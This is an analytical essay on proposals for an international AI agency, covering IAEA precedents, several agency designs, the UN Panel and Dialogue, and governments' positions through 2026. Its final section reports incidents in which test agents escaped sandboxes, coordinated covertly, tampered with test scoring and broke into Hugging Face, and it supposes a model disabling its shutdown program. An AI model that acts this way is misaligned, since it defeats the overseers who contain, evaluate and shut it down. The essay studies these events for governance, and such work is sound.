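AI moves much faster. ChatGPT came out only 22 months before the final report. If an AI agency took as long to set up as the IAEA did, governments would have had to start in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, for it to open when the report was published. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. To have an agency ready by then, governments would have to start by September 2029 if it took as long as the IAEA, and it would already be too late if it took as long as the OPCW. Many people in the field now expect such systems sooner. Two precedents are limited evidence, though, and frightened governments might work faster.

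The members may still have been right not to recommend an agency in 2024. Starting too early has drawbacks, including weak rules that are hard to change later. But governments can usually recover from wasting money on an unnecessary agency, while they may not recover from losing control of a very powerful AI system. The members admitted that they did not know how the technology would develop, which was a good reason to worry more about being late than about being early.

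### Whether continuous assessment would help

The members answered that continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue "would ensure that the world is not surprised". No one can ensure this, since by their own account the technology's evolution is unpredictable. Still, their argument is the best defence of the decision to wait, because governments that have followed the evidence for years should notice a threat sooner and spend less time arguing about the facts.

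How much time they would save depends on the details. Suppose a warning sign appears just too late for the panel's annual report or an extra one. The next report comes out 12 months later. If that report narrowly misses the dialogue's yearly meeting on risks, governments discuss it 12 months later. Creating an agency at the IAEA's pace then takes 44 months, for a total of 68 months. If the panel instead reported within three months and governments held a special meeting a month later, the total would be 48 months.

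In this example, better assessment would save 20 months, but governments would still need four years. Shared facts might also speed up the negotiations. The members cited the IPCC as proof that scientific agreement helps governments to act, but they wrote that the world had realised "only belatedly" that climate change needed a collective response.

For assessment to work even this well, researchers would need common measurements. *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, prepared by the Brussels think tank CFG for the Paris summit of February 2025, called for interim thresholds for AI risk and standard terminology. Without these, an American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same shutdown test and disagree about whether the model had failed. The experts would also need to see unreleased models and records of near misses, but the members had not proposed any right to demand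 these from companies.

Governments could cut the remaining four years only by doing some of the work before they knew they needed an agency. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, an article based partly on a report for former presidents of the General Assembly, recommends a feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI. Such a study could estimate the costs, draft the inspection rules and identify the countries that would have to join, without committing governments to create the agency.

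The inspectors' tools may take the longest to develop. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for the work needed to verify rules on data centres. If that work began only after a condition had been met, an agency might open on time and then wait more than a year for working equipment.

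## The case frontier-risk advocates made for an agency

Frontier-risk advocates believe that the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, could cause a catastrophe and need international control. Researchers had published two detailed designs for an AI body by August 2023. Two months later, Guterres appointed the advisory body's members, who would write that the case for an agency "has not been made thus far". More designs followed, some of them much stricter.

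The idea of an international AI agency predates ChatGPT. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an international AI organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and take on regulation as governments came to support it. The paper concluded that a body with binding powers would work better, but that agreement on one was "off the table" until governments knew what it was for and who would join. The Advisory Body reached roughly the same position four years later.

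### Two designs from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that could not afford their own. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, called an "Agency" in one table, would write safety standards, help governments adopt them, and possibly monitor compliance.

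The Advisory Body's scientific panel does much the same work as the first of these, and its global fund and capacity network cover part of the second. The Advisory Body recommended nothing like the safety project, and it recommended only the standard-setting part of the fourth.

Ho and colleagues left open how strict the checks should be. Under the mildest option, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would review national rules, as the FATF does, and the strictest would find and inspect large data centres. They warned that stricter checks would make it harder to get governments to agree. They also thought the organisation "may be valuable" only if advanced AI posed global risks that countries could not defend against on their own. A member of the Advisory Body could therefore have read the paper without concluding that international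 inspections were needed.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's AI rules met a minimum standard and whether the government enforced them, while national regulators would regulate the companies.

The penalty for failing certification is loss of trade. Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan start the organisation, and each bans imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. A Brazilian company that makes self-driving tractors could not sell them there until Brazil passed adequate rules. Members could also refuse to sell Brazil AI chips.

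In a stronger version, a country must write these bans into its own law before it can be certified. Japan could not then quietly keep buying the tractors without risking its own certification and its American and European customers. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a government that did so would become a target of the bans itself. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), a set of slides on the design, lists not needing a treaty among the design's advantages.

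The design deals with part of the market-access problem, because customs officers can stop a tractor at a port. But companies use AI to design and make a growing number of products, and tracing that use through a supply chain would take a lot of work. The penalty would also be weakest against the United States and China, as it would be with an AI version of the FATF.

Military and intelligence AI is exempt, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues accepted this because they expected arms control to be slower, and hoped civilian rules would be a testing ground for it. For people who fear losing control of AI, trade bans are also too slow. They put pressure on countries with lax rules over months or years, and a company there could lose control of a system before those rules change.

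### An agency that grows in steps

Belfield's paper is dated September 2024, the month of the final report. He proposed an International AI Agency that would be closer to the IAEA, because it would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules. It would grow in five steps:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes share their data and agree on how to run the tests.
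3. Governments turn the agreed methods into international safeguards at the AI summits, a series that began in Britain in 2023.
4. The agency starts to monitor whether companies and countries keep to the safeguards.
5. Auditors carry out trial inspections of data centres.

Monitoring could start modestly, with checks that a company had published the safety policy it promised and then that its security matched the policy. Later, an auditor could send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

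Belfield would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the technology's benefits, for example by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure.

He also answered three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on nuclear dangers in 1957. Belfield replied that the most important governments agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models would produce evidence on the rest. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it makes the agency depend on the test results. If the tests find little, or American and Chinese scientists disagree about what the results mean, the plan could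 stop at the second step.

Critics also object that inspectors cannot examine software the way they examine uranium. Belfield answers that inspectors can examine the equipment used to train the software.

The third criticism is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield wrote that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors but are now extensive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes data-centre audits, identity checks on cloud customers and chips that report on their own use, also holds up the IAEA as a model. It credits the agency with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. These examples are weaker than they look, because an Iranian opposition group revealed the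 secret work first, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway.

Whether the IAEA's record counts as failure depends on what an agency has to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, points out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those four failures, but people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can't accept even one, so they would need an AI agency to do much better than the IAEA. An agency with the same record would be a considerable success for anyone who expects AI accidents to be serious but survivable.

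Belfield's 2024 plan also relied on American reporting rules that Trump revoked four months later, and on a network of safety institutes that did not include China.

### Proposals to halt the most advanced AI

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposed a treaty body under the UN that would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development. It would also coordinate a joint research programme and share the benefits, with guaranteed access for smaller countries. Christoph expected setup to take five to seven years, so if governments had started at the end of 2024, they would have finished between 2029 and 2031.

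His thresholds for AGI development include a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10²² operations. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, about 230 times as much. Read literally, the threshold would cover models far weaker than one people were already using every day. The mistake shows how hard it is to define AGI in a treaty, although negotiators could pick a better number.

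The strictest design is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025. MIRI does not think developers are on course to make superintelligence safe and wants to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order and about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the site.

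Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, in a declared facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Using undeclared chips to break the ban would therefore be very slow.

That protection would not last if training methods kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years a developer would need only a ninth as many, and the 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at the legal limit in 81 days. Eventually, ordinary home computers might be enough. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better ways of building AI.

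The most troubling part of the plan is how governments would enforce its limits on research. They would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could do this but takes no position on which research they should forbid. The treaty's drafters admit that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence controlled by one company would concentrate power far more. That reply is persuasive only if someone is likely to build superintelligence soon.

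Other recent proposals are less drastic. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson proposed in 2025 that the UN convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and that the United States and China start negotiating immediately so that an initial version could exist by 2028. The paper also sketches its own graduated penalties, which would first require a violator to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring.

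The table compares the five most detailed designs.

| Design | Members | What it would check | Penalty | Offer to countries without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (2023) | Undecided between all countries and a smaller group | Anything from governments' own reports to data centres | Possible import bans and loss of access to AI or computing power | Money, technical help and possibly access to advanced AI |
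| International AI Organization (2023) | A few countries at first, then more | National rules and their enforcement | Bans on imports of goods containing AI and on exports of chips | Board seats, help with monitoring companies, shared AI |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Countries with AI safety institutes at first | Companies' commitments, then data centres | No imports of advanced chips | Chips, skills and computing infrastructure |
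| IAIGO (2024) | All countries, in a general assembly | Computing power and AI facilities | Left to an executive council | Guaranteed access to the benefits of AGI |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Chips, training runs and research | No AI chips for non-members, then sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

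### Before or after the danger appears

The Advisory Body's final report cites the 2023 statement in which hundreds of scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The report nevertheless concentrates on near-term harms and inclusion, and leaves the decision about an agency for later.

Advocates reply that some mistakes cannot be undone. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Inspectors only need to watch large training runs until such a system exists, but afterwards they would also have to watch the computers that could run it. During a delay, chips could also spread and governments could build secret data centres. Ho and colleagues were less alarmed, but they too thought some risks might require international action before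 they materialised.

The more moderate advocates are closer to the Advisory Body than this suggests. Belfield also wanted to begin with scientific assessment and shared standards, but he described the agency these steps should lead to. The Advisory Body made an agency depend on conditions that nobody can measure. A cautious government could have done almost the same things under either plan for the first two years, but Belfield's would have given it a reason to start testing inspection methods.

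Another argument for having a design ready is historical. Hatz describes research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive, such as the Baruch Plan, but such openings are short. MIRI admits that the political will for its treaty does not exist, and wrote it partly so that leaders would have a text if that changed.

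At least one member of the UN advisory body, Jaan Tallinn, had close ties to the people making these arguments. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, for which Christoph prepared his proposal. The final report does not record whether Tallinn argued for an agency.

### Every country or a small club

The Advisory Body wanted all countries involved, but most advocates would start with the countries that have advanced AI. Ho and colleagues thought small groups of countries might have to deal with urgent risks first, though they warned that such a group could find it harder to recruit other countries later.

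MIRI's draft treaty takes this furthest, giving the United States and China a veto each and letting other countries join the council's discussions only by invitation. This would allow quick decisions. The head of the technical body could lower a training threshold immediately for 30 days, and only two governments would have to agree to keep it there. But a country such as Kenya would be bound by rules it had no power to change.

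The offers in the last column of the table are also vague, since none of the five designs specifies how many chips or how much money a poorer country would get for accepting inspections. Hatz notes that critics have accused the nuclear regime of dividing the world into privileged and unprivileged states, and that relying on a club of advanced countries could do the same for AI.

Others worry that an agency would entrench the leading companies. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one. Three of the eleven people who wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft. These affiliations don't make their arguments wrong, and Trager's report stated that it did not necessarily represent their employers' views.

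Belfield answers that his rules would apply only to the five or ten companies rich enough to train frontier models, for which the cost of complying would be small. This is reasonable if the threshold rises as the frontier moves, as he intended. It works less well for MIRI's treaty, which would require a university group with a few dozen chips to keep them in a declared facility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a related objection, that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

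A club also needs its main members to want the same thing. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They see no similar understanding about AI yet. If one develops, the United States and China might agree fairly quickly, and other countries might resent the result for the same reason many resent the nuclear treaty.

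### The largest models or all AI

Most of these designs focus on the largest models. Ho and colleagues recommended this because billions of people already use AI every day and no organisation could oversee all of it. They admitted that it would be hard to decide which models to cover, since a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and available to everyone.

Critics object that an agency focused only on frontier AI would ignore the people AI is harming today. Inspecting chips would not help a woman whose bank turns her down because of biased software, and diplomats who spend three years negotiating inspections would have less time for problems like hers.

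The best reply is that the two kinds of harm call for different institutions. A national regulator can punish the bank, but it cannot stop a developer in another country from building something dangerous. On this view, governments should have both the Advisory Body's network and a narrow agency. Trager and colleagues thought their certification scheme could cover everything from biased algorithms to threats to public safety. Interest in an agency also extends beyond people who fear extinction. A French national commission on AI recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits.

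The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to unite the two groups. Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, a year after the final report. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement and an independent organisation to put them into practice.

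The signatories did not choose the red lines themselves, but their suggestions included bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, on AI in nuclear warfare, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people. Such a broad list was probably easier to sign, but it would make the organisation harder to design. Testers could examine a few dozen models to see whether they copy themselves, whereas checking for mass surveillance would mean investigating police forces and intelligence services. Many governments that would accept model testing would refuse those investigations.

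In another, much narrower appeal in late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it.

### Whether rivals would admit inspectors

All the stricter designs require governments to let foreigners examine their most valuable technology. Baker and colleagues observed that a country could put itself at a strategic disadvantage by holding back alone. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring would be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, although rivals might share an interest in safety.

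MIRI's draft treaty requires the most disclosure. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember valuable ideas they had seen. Trager and colleagues avoid this risk by having national regulators oversee companies. Other governments would then have to trust a regulator that may want to protect its own country's companies.

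Better equipment might one day let inspectors check whether a rule is being followed without seeing the code. Scher and Thiergart argue that until then, greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right, but governments would then have to give inspectors the most access in the early years, when they trusted each other least.

Rivals have accepted inspectors before. The START I treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But an inspector who reads an AI company's training code may learn how to build its model, a risk that counting missiles did not carry.

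## What governments agreed and refused after the report

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that governments had little appetite for an agency, but did not say how many supported or opposed one. Readers can test that judgement better against what governments agreed, weakened and rejected over the next 22 months than against anything in the report.

### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, days after the final report came out, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The compact's AI section, as presented in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, commits governments to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, two of the report's recommendations.

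*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the final report with helping to create both bodies. This is doubtful, because diplomats had already been negotiating the Compact for months when the report came out. The zero draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, already included a panel, a yearly dialogue, a fund and a UN office, and the next version came out in May 2024, four months before the final report. The interim report is a more likely influence. It suggested expert reports about every six months and described AI governance as "networked", and the zero draft includes six-monthly reports and a "networked multistakeholder approach".

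The zero draft of the Compact did not propose an agency, inspections or compulsory reports on AI systems. Governments had no proposed agency to remove, so the lack of one in the Compact is weak evidence that they refused it. They did cut back or ignore several milder ideas.

| Body | Zero draft of the Compact | Final report, September 2024 | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, early warning when necessary | Yearly report, quarterly digests, extra reports on new risks | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs |
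| Policy dialogue | Once a year | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Fund | $100 million at launch in 2025 | Estimated need of $350 million to $1 billion a year | A fund that Guterres announced in July 2026 |
| UN office | For digital and emerging technology | For AI | For digital and emerging technologies |

The most serious loss is early warning, which was the purpose of the members' monitoring role. The phrase "early warning" is missing from the Compact's final paragraph on the panel and from the resolution that later created the panel. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* notes that successive drafts became vaguer as diplomats looked for wording everyone could accept.

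### The mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue

Governments took another eleven months to work out the details. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page resolution, creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. No government insisted on a vote, but this does not show that every government was enthusiastic.

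The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and governments tightened this limit as they negotiated. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The third draft applied them to the resolution. The fourth, from July 2025, extended them to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution kept that wording. This leaves the same defence-ministry loophole that Trager and colleagues accepted in their certification scheme. The resolution does not specify what the Panel should do about a commercial model that an army also uses.

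The Panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its experts can report that models are getting better at evading shutdown, but they cannot recommend that governments start negotiations to create an agency. Governments can still use the Panel's findings in negotiations, as they do in climate talks with those of the IPCC, which works under much the same rule.

Access to information is a bigger problem. Under the resolution, the Panel is to synthesise and analyse "existing research", but its experts have no right to see a company's unreleased models, test results or incident records. The resolution also doesn't mention commissioning new studies, which the members had expected the panel to do as part of its monitoring role. Neither body gets new UN money. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages governments,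 companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

The Dialogue takes place alongside another UN event and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. Governments can use it to share "best practices and lessons learned". The members had wanted governments to share significant AI incidents. The resolution doesn't mention incidents, but a government could describe one as a lesson learned.

### Whether they can carry out the watching brief

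The Panel can follow published research on all three of the report's conditions: the prospect of uncontrollable systems, the deployment of untraceable ones, and signs of superintelligence. But much of the important evidence will be unpublished. Developers are the first to see whether operators can control a new model, and police and intelligence services are most likely to know about an untraceable system.

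Suppose a company's engineers find in August that an unreleased model keeps disabling the program meant to shut it down. The company has no duty to tell the Panel. If it publishes the result in December, the Panel can write a thematic brief, and governments can discuss it at the next Dialogue in May but cannot take a binding decision there. If the company never publishes, or the model belongs to an army, the Panel may have nothing to write about.

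Just before the first Dialogue, the experts warned that the evidence governments need might arrive too late to use (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The advisory body's members had given a similar warning in 2024, but governments then created a panel with no special means of getting the evidence sooner.

The resolution contains one formal route to something stronger. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also change the two mandates. Any government could use that review to ask for the Panel to have access to company records, or to raise the idea of an agency.

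### The United States and China

The Biden administration called new UN mechanisms premature in 2024. The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI altogether in September 2025, a month after the General Assembly created the Panel. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, repeated that position at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China. According to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), the declaration had 86 signatories, listed several voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate AI. American officials were apparently willing to endorse safe AI in general terms as long as no international body gained authority over it.

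The United States' refusal matters a great deal because much of the technology is there. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired a session on safety at the first Dialogue, gave figures that appear in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in all other countries 13. The United States also had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had another 15 per cent. If every country except the United States joined an agency, its inspectors could visit only about a quarter of that computing power, or about a tenth if China also stayed out.

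China was much more willing to create a new institution. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would promote joint innovation, help developing countries build AI capacity, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. The proposal covers two of the six functions the members listed for a possible agency, standards and peaceful cooperation. It leaves out monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents, coordinating emergency responses, and verifying compliance, for example by sending inspectors to data centres to check what the chips are computing.

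China's proposal still counts against part of the report's judgement. The members had written that governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. Ten months later China, one of the two leading AI powers, offered to found one, though not one that would examine Chinese developers.

China kept to the same theme in 2026, when its ambassador spoke about unequal access at the Dialogue, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping opened China's own AI conference in Shanghai with an address to an audience that included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, according to Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American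 think tank Brookings, describes the United States and China as moving further apart. They disagreed about how much international governance AI needed, but neither country's position included foreign inspections on its own territory.

### The EU and the developing countries

The European Union sounded more worried about advanced AI. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, told the Dialogue that frontier systems had capabilities unimaginable a few weeks earlier, and that AI could help criminals damage power grids. But in his statement for the EU and its members, he supported the Panel's work and asked for "a shared commitment to the principle" that technology should serve all humanity, not for an agency, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Germany announced a national institute that would evaluate advanced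 systems and work with its counterparts abroad.

This is a reasonable position for governments that already have binding AI rules at home. They can demand documents from a company that sells its models in Europe. They have much less power over a model that a company abroad is still training, and frontier-risk advocates most want inspections at that stage.

The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, over two-thirds of the UN's members, and often speaks jointly with China. Because there is no count of members' views, the group's position is the nearest available substitute. In its statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for finance, training, technology and respect for national sovereignty. It wanted the meeting to mark a move "from building institutions to building capacities", which does not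 suggest support for a new inspectorate. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance".

These governments have good reason to put access first. Rwanda's minister pointed out that a few wealthy countries have more than half of the world's data centres, so an agency that inspected data centres would do little directly for most Rwandans. Designs for an agency also tend to be vague about what poorer countries would get for joining. A detailed offer of chips and training might have changed some votes.

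Joint statements can also hide differences. Bogantes Zamora told the safety session that the world needs "a common way to prove" that countries and companies are applying their AI principles. Costa Rica wanted work to begin, before the 2027 Dialogue, on compatible incident reporting and risk classifications, and on getting countries to recognise one another's tests and audits. This proposal from a developing country would be a modest form of verification without an agency.

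The members may have been right about what governments wanted, but people outside government had different priorities. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

### What the first Dialogue said about oversight

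Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A few days earlier, at the launch of the Panel's preliminary report, Guterres had told governments, "do not wait" (Gokmen, 2026). In his opening speech, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. He was therefore asking for one of the functions that the final report had not assigned to any body.

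His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office had run the members' risk survey in 2024, described a looser arrangement. He told the safety session that the Dialogue was "not a top-down platform". He said the usual multilateral model came from the 1950s and worked well in some fields, but AI was "a different beast". He did not mention the IAEA, which opened in 1957 and is an obvious example of that model.

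The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills remain.
- Governments and developers must protect human rights, and children in particular.
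- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

None of the four mentions an oversight body, verification, incident reporting or the red lines that civil-society groups wanted in the summary. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists these red lines as bans on practices such as biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, similarly reports that the countries' own statements offered very little on a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Access to technology was the recurring theme in those statements.

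The UN did launch a new institution that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker says its job is to widen access and build trust, and that it has no regulatory role. He also quotes Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, who told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible".

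### Whether the members judged governments correctly

The members' decision not to recommend an agency with inspectors looks sound. The United States, which had most of the computing power, rejected global governance outright. The EU and the Group of 77 asked for other things, and China's proposed organisation would not verify anything. Even the modest bodies were slow to be set up. The members had looked for proposals the UN could realistically achieve within a year, but the first Dialogue opened more than 21 months after governments agreed to hold it.

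But the members may also have helped produce the result they predicted, because governments tend to weaken whatever is proposed. Governments turned a panel with an early-warning role into one that summarises existing research, and cut two dialogues a year to one. If the members had asked for an agency, governments would probably have refused, but they might have settled for a duty to report serious incidents or a right for the Panel to request company records. Because the members asked for a panel and a dialogue, governments could accept both and give up very little.

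Two facts weaken this argument. The zero draft already omitted an agency months before the final report, so if the members limited what governments would consider, they did it with the interim report, which had at least listed verification and enforcement among the functions the world needed. Later calls for more also achieved little. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026) proposed six multi-year goals for the Dialogue, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. Neither that framework nor the common verification methods Guterres called for in his speech appears among the four areas of agreement. However, a think tank's paper and a speech put much less pressure on governments than a formal recommendation with a draft text, so this is only mild evidence that a bolder report would have failed.

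The members were probably right that they could not have got an agency, and too cautious about measures stronger than a dialogue but weaker than an agency. Governments tightened the military exclusion, which shows that they would have fought over some of these measures. But neither the Compact's zero draft nor the resolution shows that they rejected a duty to report incidents.

Records from 2024 could help to settle whether the advisory body members' caution made a difference. It probably did if written submissions to the body or the Compact's negotiators show that several governments were open to an agency, and those governments dropped the subject after the final report. If almost every government was already opposed or uninterested, the caution made little difference.

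Somebody could also show governments a costed design for an agency and ask about each of its powers separately. A government that would never admit inspectors might agree to report serious incidents within three days, but its answer to a single question about "an agency" would not show that.

The review of the Compact will be a more public test of the members' judgment of governments. If a group of countries proposes a detailed agency and the others refuse to discuss it, the refusal will further support that judgment. Serious negotiations would be harder to interpret, because governments may have changed their minds since 2024 for reasons unrelated to how much the members asked for. For example, an alarming AI incident could make governments willing to consider an agency when no report would have.

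## The 2026 incidents and the renewed call for an institution

Four days after the first Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By late November, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. By then, leaders and ministers from 20 countries had also asked UN members to explore creating a new institution, and Guterres had called for independent oversight of AI within a year.

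In 2024 the Advisory Body gave three examples of developments that could justify starting work on an agency: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace, and signs of superintelligence. It did not assign anyone to decide when any of these had happened, so governments have to judge the events of 2026 for themselves.

### Control and containment

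OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent had tasks to complete alone in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* recounts that the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared their discoveries. Some tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test, and some tried to interfere with the scoring. The agents also got onto the internet, and many reached Hugging Face while looking for information that might help.

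About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and their activity spread to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The known damage was modest. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

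The agents escaped containment, since they were active on another company's computers. Whether they also escaped control is less clear. The developers halted the activity, so these agents were not beyond human control in the strongest sense. But developers can only stop a problem after they notice it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

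Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. John Thickstun of Cornell University was more sceptical in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, saying that the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly improves until people can no longer control it, had not happened. Both may be right, because Russell described a temporary loss of control and Thickstun a permanent one.

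Thickstun also suspects AI companies of advertising how powerful their products are. The suspicion is fair in general, but Hugging Face reported this break-in before OpenAI admitted to it, and outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident.

More disclosures followed. The table combines accounts by Anadolu, The Indian Express and the Hindustan Times.

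| Disclosed in 2026 | By | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had left test environments on three occasions |
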